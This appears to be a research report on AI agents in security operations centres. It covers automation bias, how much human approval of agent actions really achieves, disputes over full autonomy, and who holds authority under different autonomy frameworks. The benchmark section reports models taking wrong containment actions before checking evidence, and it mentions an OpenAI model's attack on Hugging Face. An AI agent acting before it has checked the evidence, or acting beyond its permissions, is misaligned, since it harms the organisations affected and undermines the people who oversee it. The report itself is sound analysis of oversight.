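Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount evidence against it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that its strength appears to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI that looks for software flaws, distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the software didn't flag. An analyst who approves a mistaken isolation makes an error of commission. Failing to notice that the agent closed a real alert as harmless is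 an error of omission, and an approval step can't prevent it because the agent never requests approval.

Professional experience reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms and received a deliberately wrong AI suggestion in 12 of 40 cases. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists rated 45.5% of cases correctly, down from 82.3%, and inexperienced ones rated 19.8% correctly, down from 79.7%.

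The best comparable evidence on security analysts comes from Microsoft's test of its own phishing triage agent. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports that 167 outside security analysts each classified 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Microsoft randomly assigned 52 analysts to work without AI and 56 to see the agent's verdicts and reasons. The other 59 received emails in the order the agent had chosen but were not told about the agent.

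The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono created some by changing its verdicts and writing plausible reasons for the false ones. Each analyst's queue contained one malicious email with a "non-malicious" verdict and one harmless email with a "malicious" verdict.

| Emails and agent's verdict | Analysts without AI | Analysts shown the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious email, wrongly cleared | 17% missed it | 46% missed it |
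| Harmless email, wrongly flagged | 48% called it malicious | 54% called it malicious |
| Malicious emails, correctly flagged | 82% called malicious | 88% called malicious |

Analysts who saw a wrong "non-malicious" verdict were almost three times as likely to miss the attack. Bono concludes that analysts did not rubber-stamp the "malicious" verdicts, because the differences in the other two rows were not statistically significant. But each analyst saw only one wrongly flagged email, and by a rough calculation the results are compatible with anything from a 13-point fall to a 25-point rise in wrong acceptances, so the trial can't rule out substantial rubber-stamping.

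Bono also argues that people gain little by reviewing emails the agent has cleared, since they mostly agree with it, and supports letting the agent close those emails by itself. The time this saves accounts for about 83% of the trial's main productivity gain, in which analysts found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. However, 54% of the analysts who saw a wrong "non-malicious" verdict still caught the attack, and nobody would catch it if the agent closed the email by itself. A SOC could keep some of that protection by having analysts review a sample of cleared emails with the verdicts hidden, because analysts without AI caught 83% of these attacks.

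### Whether explanations help

Explanations can make overreliance worse, but according to *Trusting the Tool*, they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the whole task. An analyst can quickly check an agent's statement that "the change calendar shows no maintenance" if it links to the entry, whereas a fluent paragraph about suspicious behavior may only make the verdict more persuasive.

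Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, compared four kinds of explanation. Rajhans works for Palo Alto Networks, which sells AI security products. Twelve analysts and 12 graduate students each classified 16 simulated alerts, four with each kind:

| Explanation | Correct decisions | Average time per alert |
|---|---|---|
| A confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 seconds |
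| Two or three sentences of reasoning | 71% | 16.7 seconds |
| What would change the verdict, such as a different source address | 78% | 21.2 seconds |
| A confidence bar with optional reasoning | 82% | 19.1 seconds |

Novices tended to trust the written reasoning too much. The third kind of explanation led to higher accuracy than the first two but took the most mental effort, which could be a problem late in a night shift. Every alert came with an explanation, so the experiment didn't test whether explanations are better than none. Rajhans treats the design advice as preliminary because the sample was small.

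Showing people what automation is doing may also help less with agents than with simpler tools. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found the expected benefits for automation of individual plant components, but not for automation that took over whole procedures.

Trust can also depend on how a recommendation is worded and how well the software performs early on. Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, watched people handle simulated alerts with an AI tool. Some checked its advice less and less before accepting it, while others who saw an early mistake stayed skeptical even after the tool improved. Confident wording increased acceptance. The paper doesn't give a sample size and some participants weren't analysts, so these patterns are worth testing but aren't a sound basis for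 prediction.

Asking people for their own judgment before they see the AI's also reduces overreliance, and *Trusting the Tool* lists it among the methods that work. This method would suit a decision about a payment server, but on routine workstations it would lose much of the time the agent saves, because the analyst has to investigate before reading the agent's conclusion.

### What other SOC studies measured

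Another vendor-linked study, Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025), found that analysts using Dropzone AI's investigation product finished simulated investigations 45–61% faster and with 22–29% higher accuracy. Dropzone AI's announcement calls the 148-participant study independent, although it tested the company's own product. The study covered escalated alerts, where a person has to confirm a malicious finding, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025). These gains support the lumberjack prediction about routine performance, but average accuracy can't show how analysts respond when the AI is wrong.

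In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), Tariq, Singh and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, had 34 people classify phishing emails and 24 look for network intrusions. Working with a language model reduced false alarms in the phishing task and the number of missed attacks in the intrusion task, and participants kept some of the improvement when they later worked alone. This is encouraging for training, but the study was mainly about helping non-experts.

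CSIRO researchers also studied AI use in a working SOC. In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) analyzed 3,090 questions that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire asked GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. CSIRO and eSentire funded the work. Analysts asked about commands, such as what a line of code would do, in about 31% of the questions, and for help with writing in 22%. They asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious, in only about 4%.

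Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that analysts prefer evidence to recommendations and want to keep the decision themselves. The setup may explain part of the result, because GPT-4 couldn't access the SOC's systems and company policy barred analysts from giving it confidential data, so it often lacked the evidence for a verdict. Participation was voluntary, and one analyst asked roughly 600 of the questions. The researchers did not measure speed or accuracy, and *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* cautions that adoption figures do not show that investigations improved. CSIRO's *AI cybersecurity study* announces a follow-up that will use two years of data and compare logs with analysts' accounts.

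### Two minutes for each approval

If an agent sends one analyst 240 approval requests during an eight-hour shift, the analyst has two minutes for each request, assuming no breaks and no other work.

That number of requests is plausible for a large SOC. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, tested AI triage on 1,247 alerts from a simulated attack. Their best system missed 3.1% of the malicious alerts and referred 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, writes that enterprises face more than 3,000 alerts a day. If a system referred the same share of 3,000 alerts, analysts would receive 552 a day, or 184 in each of three shifts.

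Two minutes is far less than a full investigation takes. *SherAgent* (2026), a paper on an AI tool for tracing attacks, reports from a user study that analysts need 10 to 20 minutes to triage and investigate one high-severity alert.

| Time per request | Requests one analyst can check in a shift | Analysts needed for 240 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 240 | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 48 | 5 |
| 20 minutes | 24 | 10 |

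An analyst can work faster by reading the agent's summary, but the approval then depends on what the summary includes. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), by researchers who worked as analysts in a SOC while studying an AI assistant there, describes an earlier study with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. In that study, fully automatic summaries often omitted critical details or contained factual errors. Summaries that analysts and AI wrote together were easier to read and took the analysts less effort.

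Requests also don't arrive at regular intervals. If they arrive at random and every check takes the same time, a standard queueing formula gives the long-run average wait before the analyst opens a request as *us*/(2(1 − *u*)), where *s* is the time per check and *u* is the share of the shift the analyst spends checking. At 30 requests an hour and 90 seconds per check, *u* is 0.75 and the average wait is a little over two minutes. At 114 seconds per check, *u* is 0.95 and the average wait is about 18 minutes, more than half of the 29 minutes a criminal intruder takes on average to reach a second computer.

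#### When approval stops more good actions than bad ones

An approver can also reject correct requests. Suppose all 240 requests are to isolate workstations, and 12 (5%) are mistaken and 228 are correct. If the approver performed like the analysts who saw verdicts in Bono's trial, they would accept 54% of the mistaken requests and 88% of the correct ones. They would prevent five or six mistaken isolations and block about 27 correct ones.

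At those rates, the approver blocks more correct isolations than mistaken ones unless the agent is wrong in more than about 21% of its requests. For ordinary workstations, where a missed intrusion usually does more harm than a mistaken isolation, requiring approval could leave the company worse off. For a payment server, preventing nearly half of the mistakes might be worth the delays and wrong refusals. Classifying an email from screenshots differs from deciding whether to isolate a machine, so a SOC would need to measure its own rates before relying on this calculation.

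An autonomy level defined by human approval guarantees that someone approved each request, but not that they investigated it. A SOC with ten requests a shift and another with 240 can both be at Gartner's Level 3, but analysts have time to investigate each request only in the first. To measure how much analysts check, a SOC could record the time they spend on each request and occasionally insert a fake one that they should reject, with the isolation command disabled in case they approve it.

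### How far the laboratory results carry over

AI's benefit on routine tasks is the finding most likely to carry over to a working SOC. Both vendor-linked and independent studies found that people did security tasks better with AI, and there is little reason to expect this gain to disappear in practice, though its size will vary.

Automation bias probably carries over to working SOCs too, since it appeared among radiologists and among security analysts reading emails. Its effect on a full investigation is less certain, because Rajhans's participants spent about 20 seconds on each alert and Bono's spent less than a minute on each email, while a real analyst may have 20 minutes, more logs and a colleague to ask. A SOC that gives its analysts only seconds to approve an isolation resembles these experiments more closely.

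The prediction that supervision gets steadily worse at each higher level has much weaker support. The evidence comes mostly from students doing simplified tasks. The main experiment with licensed crews did not reproduce the decline, although it left out failures of the automation itself. *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (Pak, 2026) leaves open whether these effects persist, intensify or change with generative AI.

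A single autonomy level may also hide the failure that matters most, because SOC tools depend on one another. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) describes a simulated air traffic task in which people had help from a tool that highlighted aircraft that might collide and from a more advanced tool. They were worse at detecting the advanced tool's failures when the highlighting also failed, apparently because they relied on the highlighting to know where to look. A SOC's alerts and its agent often draw on the same logs, so an intruder who switches off logging can both mislead the agent and remove the alert that would have prompted an analyst to check the agent.

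## The dispute over a fully autonomous SOC

Autonomy scales for SOCs differ on whether full autonomy is possible or desirable. SentinelOne treats its highest level as hypothetical, Shuja argues against aiming for L5, and Zeltser's scale has no level without human audits. The disagreement matters for ordinary decisions because numbered levels can make the top one look like the goal, and a manager who expects software to take over the SOC may stop hiring junior analysts now.

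Part of the dispute is over what "autonomous" means. Some critics use it for a system that runs without direct human control, others for a SOC with no people in it. If an agent isolates a workstation at 3 a.m. and an analyst reads the log at 9 a.m., the SOC arguably meets the first definition that night but not the second.

### The case against

Allie Mellen, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, made the best-known argument against a fully autonomous SOC in *The “Autonomous SOC” Is A Pipe Dream* (2022). She argues that security tools have to follow rules, while attackers look for gaps in those rules or attack the tools themselves. If a company watches all its computers closely, an intruder can look for a vulnerable employee instead. Mellen anticipates the objection that a computer beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, and replies that chess players agree to follow a fixed set of rules.

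Mellen also objects that each step added to a playbook narrows the range of attacks it fits. For example, a playbook might isolate a computer, check a suspicious file, delete it and then remove the phishing email that delivered it. This works well only for attacks that arrive by phishing email. Mellen concludes that the autonomous SOC "will never be a reality".

Gartner reached the same conclusion in December 2024 in *Predict 2025: There Will Never Be an Autonomous SOC*. The report states that "humans will always contribute critical skills to the SOC" and advises leaders to use AI to support staff, not replace them. In Nation Thailand's *Can security operations ever be fully autonomous?* (2025), Gartner analyst Pete Shoard argues that complete automation would need flawless accuracy, which nobody can achieve, and that by the time a team has automated one thing, ten new problems have appeared.

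Anton Chuvakin, a former Gartner analyst who now works on security at Google Cloud, makes a more limited claim. Chuvakin, in *A Brief Guide for Dealing with ‘Humanless SOC’ Idiots*, a self-described rant, gives three main reasons:

- Some of the knowledge an investigation needs exists only in people's heads.
- Creative attackers adapt to automated defenses.
- Company data is often poor, like an asset inventory that nobody has updated since 2008.

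Chuvakin applies the argument about attackers only to the short and medium term, and makes no promises about the long term.

### Work that people should keep

Better software could in principle disprove the claim that machines can't outthink attackers, but not the claim that people should keep certain work even if a machine does it well.

In *Is the future of the SOC autonomous?*, an interview published by the automation vendor Tines, Mellen argues that analysts must validate everything the AI does because they are responsible for the actions they take. This rule would apply however accurate the agent was. It is also hard to carry out. SANS calculates that a company with 4,500 alerts a day would need nearly 94 full-time analysts to spend ten minutes on each. A person can also be responsible for a decision without having checked it individually, as a SOC manager already is when a playbook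 isolates a computer overnight.

Gartner's concern about skills is more convincing. Shoard forecasts that 75% of SOC teams will lose some of their basic analysis skills by 2030 because of automation. D'Hoinne and Shoard, in *Security Skills Gap to Leave One-Third of Senior Roles Vacant by 2028*, share SentinelOne's and Microsoft's concern about how junior analysts will learn the job. Neither article gives data or a method for its forecast, but automation could plausibly erode these skills, and a better agent could make the loss worse by leaving analysts with less to practice on.

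Some managers don't want to hand over control. Upendra Mardikar, the security chief at the financial company TIAA, told a 2025 Gartner conference, "We don't want complete autonomy," according to Cybersecurity Dive.

### What AI could do in 2026

Mellen's 2022 argument came before AI agents, which don't depend on prewritten steps, so the objection to long playbooks is now much weaker. Several tests in 2026 measured how well agents do the rest of the SOC's work.

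*LEGION* (Amouyal, Glick and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at a security vendor, tested five agent designs on 74 attack scenarios in simulated companies. The companies' logs also contained harmless activity that looked suspicious, such as an employee logging in from abroad on an unfamiliar device. The agents reported 82–88% of the addresses, domains and similar traces that belonged to the attacks, but 28–39% of what they reported was unrelated. An agent that blocked everything it reported would cut off a lot of legitimate traffic.

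The agents handled long attacks better than the researchers had expected. For campaigns lasting several days, they reached 86–91% of the conclusions a competent investigator should reach, compared with 96–97% for attacks lasting hours. In a further test of one design, tripling the amount of harmless activity that looked suspicious made little difference.

False alarms were also the main weakness of an agent that Amazon Web Services built and tested. Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026), in *SIR-Bench*, report that it detected 97.1% of real incidents but correctly rejected only 73.4% of false alarms. Suppose a SOC receives 1,000 alerts, of which 50 are real attacks, and the agent performs at those rates:

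| | Agent treats as real | Agent dismisses |
|---|---|---|
| 50 real attacks | 49 | 1 |
| 950 false alarms | 253 | 697 |

If the agent isolated a computer each time it classified an alert as real, about five in six isolations would be mistakes. That share would be lower in a SOC where a larger proportion of alerts were real, or if the agent acted only on high-confidence classifications.

Some models also act too soon. *OpenSec* (January 2026) tested four leading models on 40 simulated incidents each. GPT-5.2 took at least one wrong containment action in 82.5% of incidents, and it had looked up trusted evidence about the target before only 37.5% of its containment actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took wrong containment actions in 45% of incidents, but took no containment action in 37.5%. The models identified the real threat when they acted, so the paper locates the problem "in restraint, not detection".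 Stronger models have appeared since, and a SOC would need to test whether they avoid wrong containment actions separately from how well they find attacks.

Cleaning up after an attack is harder still. In *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models disk copies and security alerts from ten compromised cloud machines, and asked them to explain each intrusion and plan a fix. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 72.4%, and no model found and planned fixes for everything on any one machine. On average, the models scored 58.8% on detecting persistence mechanisms, the changes an intruder makes to keep or regain access. An agent that missed one could clean a workstation and reconnect it while the intruder could still get in.

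*APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) bears on Chuvakin's point about data. It varied which logs were available to eleven models investigating reconstructions of real attacks. The models gathered enough evidence to establish 44.3% of the attackers' actions that the available logs could have shown. The evidence they cited in their reports supported only 25.0%, so a manager could have confirmed less from the reports than the models had found.

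These results are a good reason not to leave a whole SOC to AI today, but they don't show that full autonomy is impossible, and newer models may already do better. They also leave parts of the skeptics' case untested. Most of the tests use attacks prepared in advance, so the attacker can't change plans when the agent responds. The evidence is also in the logs or on the disk, so the agent doesn't have to find out something that only a technician knows.

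Mellen's claim that technology lacks human ingenuity looks weaker than it did in 2022. An earlier Forrester post, *Stop Trying To Take Humans Out Of Security Operations*, called cybersecurity "a fight between humans". By July 2026, Forrester's *Microsoft’s Project Perception Announcement And How To Implement It Right* was citing an OpenAI model's attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Software can now attack in ways its makers didn't intend, but that doesn't show it can notice someone else's unexpected attack, which takes a different skill.

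Human analysts make mistakes too, which weakens Gartner's accuracy argument. In one comparison in Bono's phishing trial, analysts working without AI missed 17% of the malicious emails. A SOC needs to know whether the software's mistakes would do more harm than its current team's mistakes and delays, and that depends on the action being automated.

### The case for acting without approval

The strongest reason to let software act alone is speed. Criminal intruders take an average of 29 minutes to reach a second computer, and an analyst's approval that comes later can't stop that first move.

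The number of alerts is another reason. Help Net Security's *Why SOCs are moving toward autonomous security operations in 2026* reports that security teams at mid-sized companies processed over 4,000 alerts a day in late 2025 and argues that "the math no longer works" for human teams.

Calls for more autonomy grew stronger in 2026. In July, Aubley (2026) wrote in *Autonomous AI Defense* that it was time to take AI "off the leash" so that defenders could remediate threats at machine speed. In October, Morgan (2026) argued in *SOC is evolving to autonomous defense* that attacks were outpacing human-led security operations. Morgan runs Splunk's security business and was announcing products that help customers "defend autonomously" while keeping people in control. Ferguson (2026) responded to the same trend more cautiously in *Assume Autonomy*, urging security leaders to rethink authority and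 oversight before machine-speed decisions outpace human control.

The arguments from speed and volume support different kinds of autonomy. Speed is a reason to let software isolate a workstation at 3 a.m. without waiting for human approval, but not to let it decide how much risk the company should accept, because nobody has to make that decision in 29 minutes. Volume is a reason to let software investigate alerts alone, which it can do for 4,000 alerts without permission to isolate anything. A SOC could accept both arguments in full and still employ people to set limits, handle unusual cases and answer for the results.

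A company that requires human approval before isolating its payment servers may be right to keep that requirement. SentinelOne's description of a "journey" to the autonomous SOC obscures this by making the company seem to have stopped partway.

SentinelOne and Splunk sell products for moving toward an autonomous SOC. Chuvakin suggests that some people believe in a SOC without humans because their venture funding depends on it, yet Chuvakin's own employer sells security software. Kaspersky is also a vendor, but its *Is it possible to build a fully autonomous SOC?* agrees with Gartner that a SOC will "never" be fully autonomous, and warns that autonomy is unlikely to help organizations with poor data collection or no standard response procedures. Gartner and Forrester sell advice to the managers whose teams are under discussion.

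### Positions in between

Shuja stops at L4 on moral grounds, so more capable software wouldn't change that position. Reavis says L5 doesn't suit companies today, which leaves open the possibility that it will later. Following either of them would give a SOC much the same result now, but their advice could diverge as the technology improves.

At the 2025 Gartner conference, Microsoft's Hammad Rajjoub predicted that agents would be able to modify and improve themselves within a year and a half. Microsoft's product plans the following summer were more cautious. *Microsoft’s Project Perception Bets on Agents That Act, Not Just Alert* (Montenegro, 2026) reports that Microsoft left autonomous remediation out of the preview of its new security agents. The company planned to add reversible actions, such as isolating a machine, later in 2026 and to keep human approval for riskier ones, such as patching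 a computer. Isolation comes first because it can be reversed, which is also why it qualifies as a Write action in Zeltser's matrix.

Forrester recommended giving each of those agents only the permissions it needs at the time, recording enough to diagnose failures, and preventing irreversible actions. This is less dismissive than "pipe dream", although these agents mainly strengthen a company's defenses and wouldn't replace a SOC.

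Gartner's position has also become harder to sum up as "never". In September 2025, it promoted an "Autonomous Cyber Immune System" and said organizations would need countermeasures that act "independently of humans" (Gartner, 2025). These countermeasures are meant to stop attackers before they strike, so they don't directly contradict the forecast about SOCs. In *The Roles Required for the AI-Enabled SOC*, Gartner expects security operations teams to have 50% more engineers than analysts by 2028, with people still on staff but fewer of them reading alerts.

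### How far SOCs have gone

Surveys show that SOCs adopted AI quickly but that few let it act alone. Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Security Operations, 2025* (2025) reports that 42% of cybersecurity leaders were piloting or using AI agents to detect and respond to threats, and another 46% planned to within a year. Crowley (2026), in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, found that 79% of 444 respondents used AI or machine learning, 36% as part of a defined SOC workflow and 43% outside one. Crowley thinks an analyst who trusts a tool is a bigger risk than a bad tool.

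*2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) is the source of the figures Zeltser cites on strict (41%) and informal (39%) use of generative AI. The most common tasks were analyzing logs, explaining threats and writing code, so the 39% may not be letting an agent isolate computers without rules. Half of the security leaders reported a formal program for managing AI risk, compared with 36% of practitioners, so even formal programs may not reach the people doing the work.

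Among organizations already using AI for security, 7% described their deployment as fully autonomous, meaning it ran with very little oversight. That is about 5% of the 536 respondents. All of them came from organizations that were using AI or planning to, so the share among companies in general is probably lower. Bromiley works for Prophet Security, which sells an AI SOC product, and another vendor sponsored the survey.

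Darktrace's *Chapter 3* reports the vendor's own survey, in which 14% of security professionals let AI take some remediation actions independently, 70% let it act with human approval, and 13% let it only recommend actions. In Bromiley's survey, 39% used AI for automated incident response, but that figure doesn't separate responses that waited for approval from those that didn't. Neither survey shows how often AI isolated a workstation without approval and how often it did something smaller, such as quarantining a file.

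Bromiley also asked where practitioners were confident in AI's decisions without human involvement:

| Task | Share who were confident |
|---|---|
| Classifying threats | 49% |
| Prioritizing vulnerabilities | 40% |
| Triage | 37% |
| Incident response | 37% |
| Confirming that a threat is real | 30% |
| Spotting unusual behavior | 29% |

More people trusted AI to respond to an incident than to confirm that there was one. Responding before confirming an attack would make sense for a reversible action, such as isolating a workstation, but it would be a poor approach to an irreversible one, such as wiping a disk.

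Experience with AI hasn't removed the doubts. In the same survey, 63% of practitioners reported significant shortcomings when AI detected or responded to threats, up from 45% a year earlier, and about two-thirds said AI had misdirected their team at least once in the past year. Yet only 25% tracked the share of real threats their AI caught, and 17% formally tracked its false-positive rate. A SOC that measures neither has little evidence for deciding whether to let an AI agent isolate workstations without human approval.

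## Who holds authority at a given level

Frameworks use "Level 3" for two arrangements that need very different staffing. When a workstation needs to be isolated at 3 a.m., Level 3 in Gartner (2026) means that the agent prepares the command and an analyst approves it before it runs. For Reavis, Zeltser, and Mohsin and colleagues, it means that the agent isolates the workstation by itself, within written limits, and then pages the on-call lead.

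### Two isolations on every scale

The table grades both isolations on the main scales, assuming an ordinary workstation that analysts can reconnect.

| Scale | Approved isolation | Unattended isolation, then a page |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank, 1–10 | Step 5 | Step 7 |
| Reavis, 0–5 | Level 1 | Level 3 |
| Zeltser, L0–L4 for each class of action | Write L2 | Write L3 |
| Mohsin and colleagues, 0–4 | Level 2 by definition, Level 1 in their workflow | Level 3 |
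| Gartner, 1–4 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
| Agentic Trust Framework, four job titles | Junior | Senior |
| D3 Security, AL1–AL4 | AL2, or AL3 if the agent writes the response plan | AL4 |
| Feng and colleagues, L1–L5 | L4 | L5 is the nearest fit |
| Zheng and colleagues, allowed levels 1–5 | Level 3 | Level 3 |
| SentinelOne maturity model, 0–4 | Level 1 for a playbook, 2 or 3 with AI | Level 1 for a playbook, 3 or 4 for an AI agent |
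| Shuja, L0–L5 | L2 or L3; L1 if governance is at L1 | L3 if isolation counts as low-risk, L4 if high-impact; L1 if governance is at L1 |

Approved and unattended isolation are one level apart on Gartner's scale and two levels apart on Reavis's, where an agent at the level between them needs approval for a whole plan rather than for each action. If a company lets its SOC manager raise any agent by one level without asking anyone, the manager therefore gets much more power under Gartner's scale.

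Mohsin and colleagues place host isolation that needs human approval at two different levels. They define Level 2 as software that acts with human approval, but their description of response workflows assigns Level 1 to software that recommends isolating a host and needs a Tier 2 analyst's approval. Tier 2 analysts investigate the alerts that junior staff escalate. The workflow description is more useful in one respect, because it specifies the approver's rank.

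Zheng and colleagues give both isolations the same level because they accept either approval or a way to undo the action as a safeguard. This makes sense as a judgment about risk, but a manager can't tell from the level whether an analyst has to be on duty to approve the action.

In SentinelOne's framework, who holds authority depends on the technology. A playbook can quarantine a computer at Level 1, while a Level 3 agent takes only "lower-risk response actions". SentinelOne doesn't specify whether isolating one workstation counts as lower-risk, so an agent that does this on its own could be at Level 3 or Level 4.

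Shuja's answer depends on how risky isolation is judged to be and on a judgment about governance. Risk matters because L3 requires approval only for high-impact actions, which Shuja doesn't list. If a cautious SOC manager reclassifies isolation as high-impact but doesn't change the software's permissions, the system moves from L3 to L4. Governance matters because the weakest of Shuja's four dimensions sets the level.

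### Five questions about the unattended isolation

Suppose the written limits allow the agent to isolate employee workstations after a high-confidence detection, up to five in one incident. It isolates the accounts workstation at 3:02, and the on-call lead gets a page at 3:03. To find out who has authority over that isolation, the SOC manager needs to ask five questions:

| Question | Frameworks that name a person or role | Frameworks that leave it open |
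|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the limits? | Zeltser: the security leader who owns the matrix | Reavis: unspecified people; Gartner and Shuja: limits with no named author |
| Who can widen them? | Zeltser: the accountable person | Reavis: the approver depends on the level, not the limits |
| Who can stop or reverse the isolation? | Zeltser: the people named under "gate" and "safeguard"; Mohsin and colleagues: analysts with override controls | Gartner: fast rollback and circuit breakers |
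| Who can revoke the permission? | Zeltser: the accountable person | Reavis: perhaps an automatic drop in level |
| Who answers for it? | Zeltser: the SOC manager, or the on-call lead after hours | Gartner: the organization, with a clear owner for the agent's behavior |

In Zeltser's matrix, the answers to all five questions are in the columns other than autonomy level. "Write L3" identifies who is in charge no better than any other Level 3, so a SOC that copies only the levels loses those answers.

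#### Writing and widening the limits

More people can change the agent's limits than the matrix shows. The SOC manager may write "employee workstations only", but the IT department decides which machines the asset inventory lists as workstations. A detection engineer decides what counts as high-confidence. If the engineer lowers that threshold to catch more attacks, the agent can isolate more computers even though nobody has edited the written limits. A SOC can address this by requiring the accountable person to approve any change to the inventory or detection rules that widens what the agent may do.

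Someone also has to turn the written limits into product settings. Reavis wants limits that software can read and enforce, but Shuja reports that no formal language exists for specifying SOC governance. A vendor engineer may end up interpreting what the manager wrote, and the manager should test the resulting settings. If the SOC accepts the vendor's default limits, the vendor has in effect set the policy.

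Reavis ties sign-off to the level, so an agent's authority can increase greatly within a level without new sign-off. An agent that may isolate five workstations and one that may isolate 500 are both at Level 3, so the larger limit doesn't require a more senior signature unless the SOC adds its own rule. In Zeltser's matrix, the cap is part of the permission, so the accountable person decides whether to raise it.

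#### Stopping, reversing and revoking

The on-call lead is paged only after the unattended isolation, so they can reverse it but not prevent it. At Level 3 of Mohsin and colleagues' framework, analysts can intervene through live monitoring and override controls, which requires someone to be watching. Gartner's circuit breaker can halt an agent without anyone watching, but only after the agent crosses a threshold.

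The power to reverse an isolation also needs limits. In Zeltser's sample row, the help desk can release a machine within minutes. An intruder could phone the help desk, pretend to be the accounts employee and ask for the workstation to be reconnected. The help desk should therefore check who is calling, and check with the SOC before releasing a machine still under investigation.

An agent keeps its permission to isolate a workstation after someone releases the machine, so it may isolate it again if the same detection fires a minute later. Someone on duty at 3 a.m. therefore needs the authority to suspend the permission as well as reverse the action. The SOC can let the on-call lead suspend the permission and leave the decision to restore it to the SOC manager.

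#### Answering for the result

Gartner holds that accountability for an autonomous agent's results "remains with the organization". This matters to customers and regulators because the company can't blame its software. But it leaves open which employee has to explain an action such as isolating a system. Gartner goes further by calling for "clear ownership", though the SOC still has to choose the owner.

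In Reavis's framework, a formal review board approves Level 3 deployments. The board can explain why the company let the agent isolate machines unattended, but probably not why the agent chose a particular workstation. Mohsin and colleagues assign policy oversight and risk management to Tier 4, the most senior SOC staff, but in a footnote they exclude the governance of human-AI collaboration from the paper's scope. Their framework is meant to divide tasks between people and software, so a SOC that adopts it still has to decide who is accountable.

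### What a level can make clear

Reavis estimates that most organizations deploying AI agents have no formal way to classify autonomy and instead decide case by case how much to allow. He bases this on conversations and industry surveys and gives no figure. If he is roughly right, organizations that don't assign even an imperfect autonomy level often have no record of how much autonomy they decided to allow.

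A shared vocabulary would help with this. Shuja credits the driving standard's success to "definitional clarity" rather than technical innovation, and Reavis says the standard helped regulators, insurers and manufacturers set expectations and define liability. SOCs could get some of the same benefit within a company or contract that uses one named scale. A level number alone isn't enough, because most of the scales in the table number the levels differently.

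Levels also make it easier to notice when people stop approving actions and start auditing them. Auditing is a different job, and someone needs time each morning to do it. Without levels, a SOC might treat a product update that turns off approval as routine maintenance. If the update moves the agent from Level 3 to Level 4 on Gartner's scale, the manager has a reason to ask who agreed to it.

A change of level can also prompt senior sign-off, as Reavis intends. Reavis compares this with drones, where higher autonomy in populated areas brings stricter certification and operator training requirements, so location matters as well as level. The Cloud Security Alliance's risk assessment similarly combines autonomy with how critical the system is, what the agent can access and how far damage could spread. The level is easier to defend as one of several inputs than as an overall assessment of the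 agent.

### The Defense Science Board's objection

The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, recommended abandoning autonomy levels in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report mainly about drones and other uncrewed vehicles. The board's task force reviewed many of the autonomy-level studies the Defense Department had funded and found them "not particularly helpful to the autonomy design process".

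One reason was that a system can be at several levels at once. Some of its functions may need a person's approval while others run unattended, and the division can change during a mission. In the 3 a.m. incident, the agent searches the logs and isolates the workstation by itself, but has to ask before it disables the employee's account. By morning, when the SOC is preparing to reconnect the workstation, the manager may want a person to approve every step. Zeltser's separate levels for each class of action handle the difference between actions, but they handle the change over time only if the written limits distinguish between containment and recovery.

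The Defense Science Board also objected to how military programs had used Sheridan's levels. It regarded the levels as a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine are working together at a given moment, but the programs had turned them into a development plan with higher levels as milestones. According to the task force, this drew attention to the computer's functions and away from the people using it, and staff then had to fill the gaps. A SOC could make the same mistake by setting a goal of "Level 4 by next year" without asking who will handle calls from employees whose computers go offline.

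As a replacement, the task force proposed a framework that looks at a system in three ways:

- **By rank.** It lists the decisions that the vehicle's operator, the team leader and the mission commander each make, and which of them the computer makes or shares.
- **By phase.** It sets out how the division of work changes between planning, carrying out and ending a mission. People can set the limits on delegated authority during planning.
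- **By trade-off.** It compares benefits with side effects. For example, a system that follows its plan efficiently may be slow to notice that the plan no longer fits.

An autonomy level doesn't distinguish between ranks in a SOC. Suppose an agent isolates a workstation unattended. The agent decides whether the workstation falls within the limits, the on-call lead decides whether to isolate a server as well, and the SOC manager sets the limits. All three decisions belong to the same incident, but only the agent's decision affects the level.

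The Defense Science Board criticized levels as a design tool, based on its own observation of military programs rather than a comparison of systems designed with and without levels. It thought the military used too little autonomy and that talk of levels worsened commanders' fears of uncontrolled machines. Its critique is a strong argument against giving a whole SOC one number or treating the top level as a target, but a weaker one against recording a level for one action in one workflow, where the level describes a decision that someone has already made.

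### Approval and the moral crumple zone

When an analyst approves an isolation, the log records their name, which makes them the easiest person to blame if the isolation was a mistake. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people can be blamed for the failure of an automated system they had little control over. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver; in Elish's analogy, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology.

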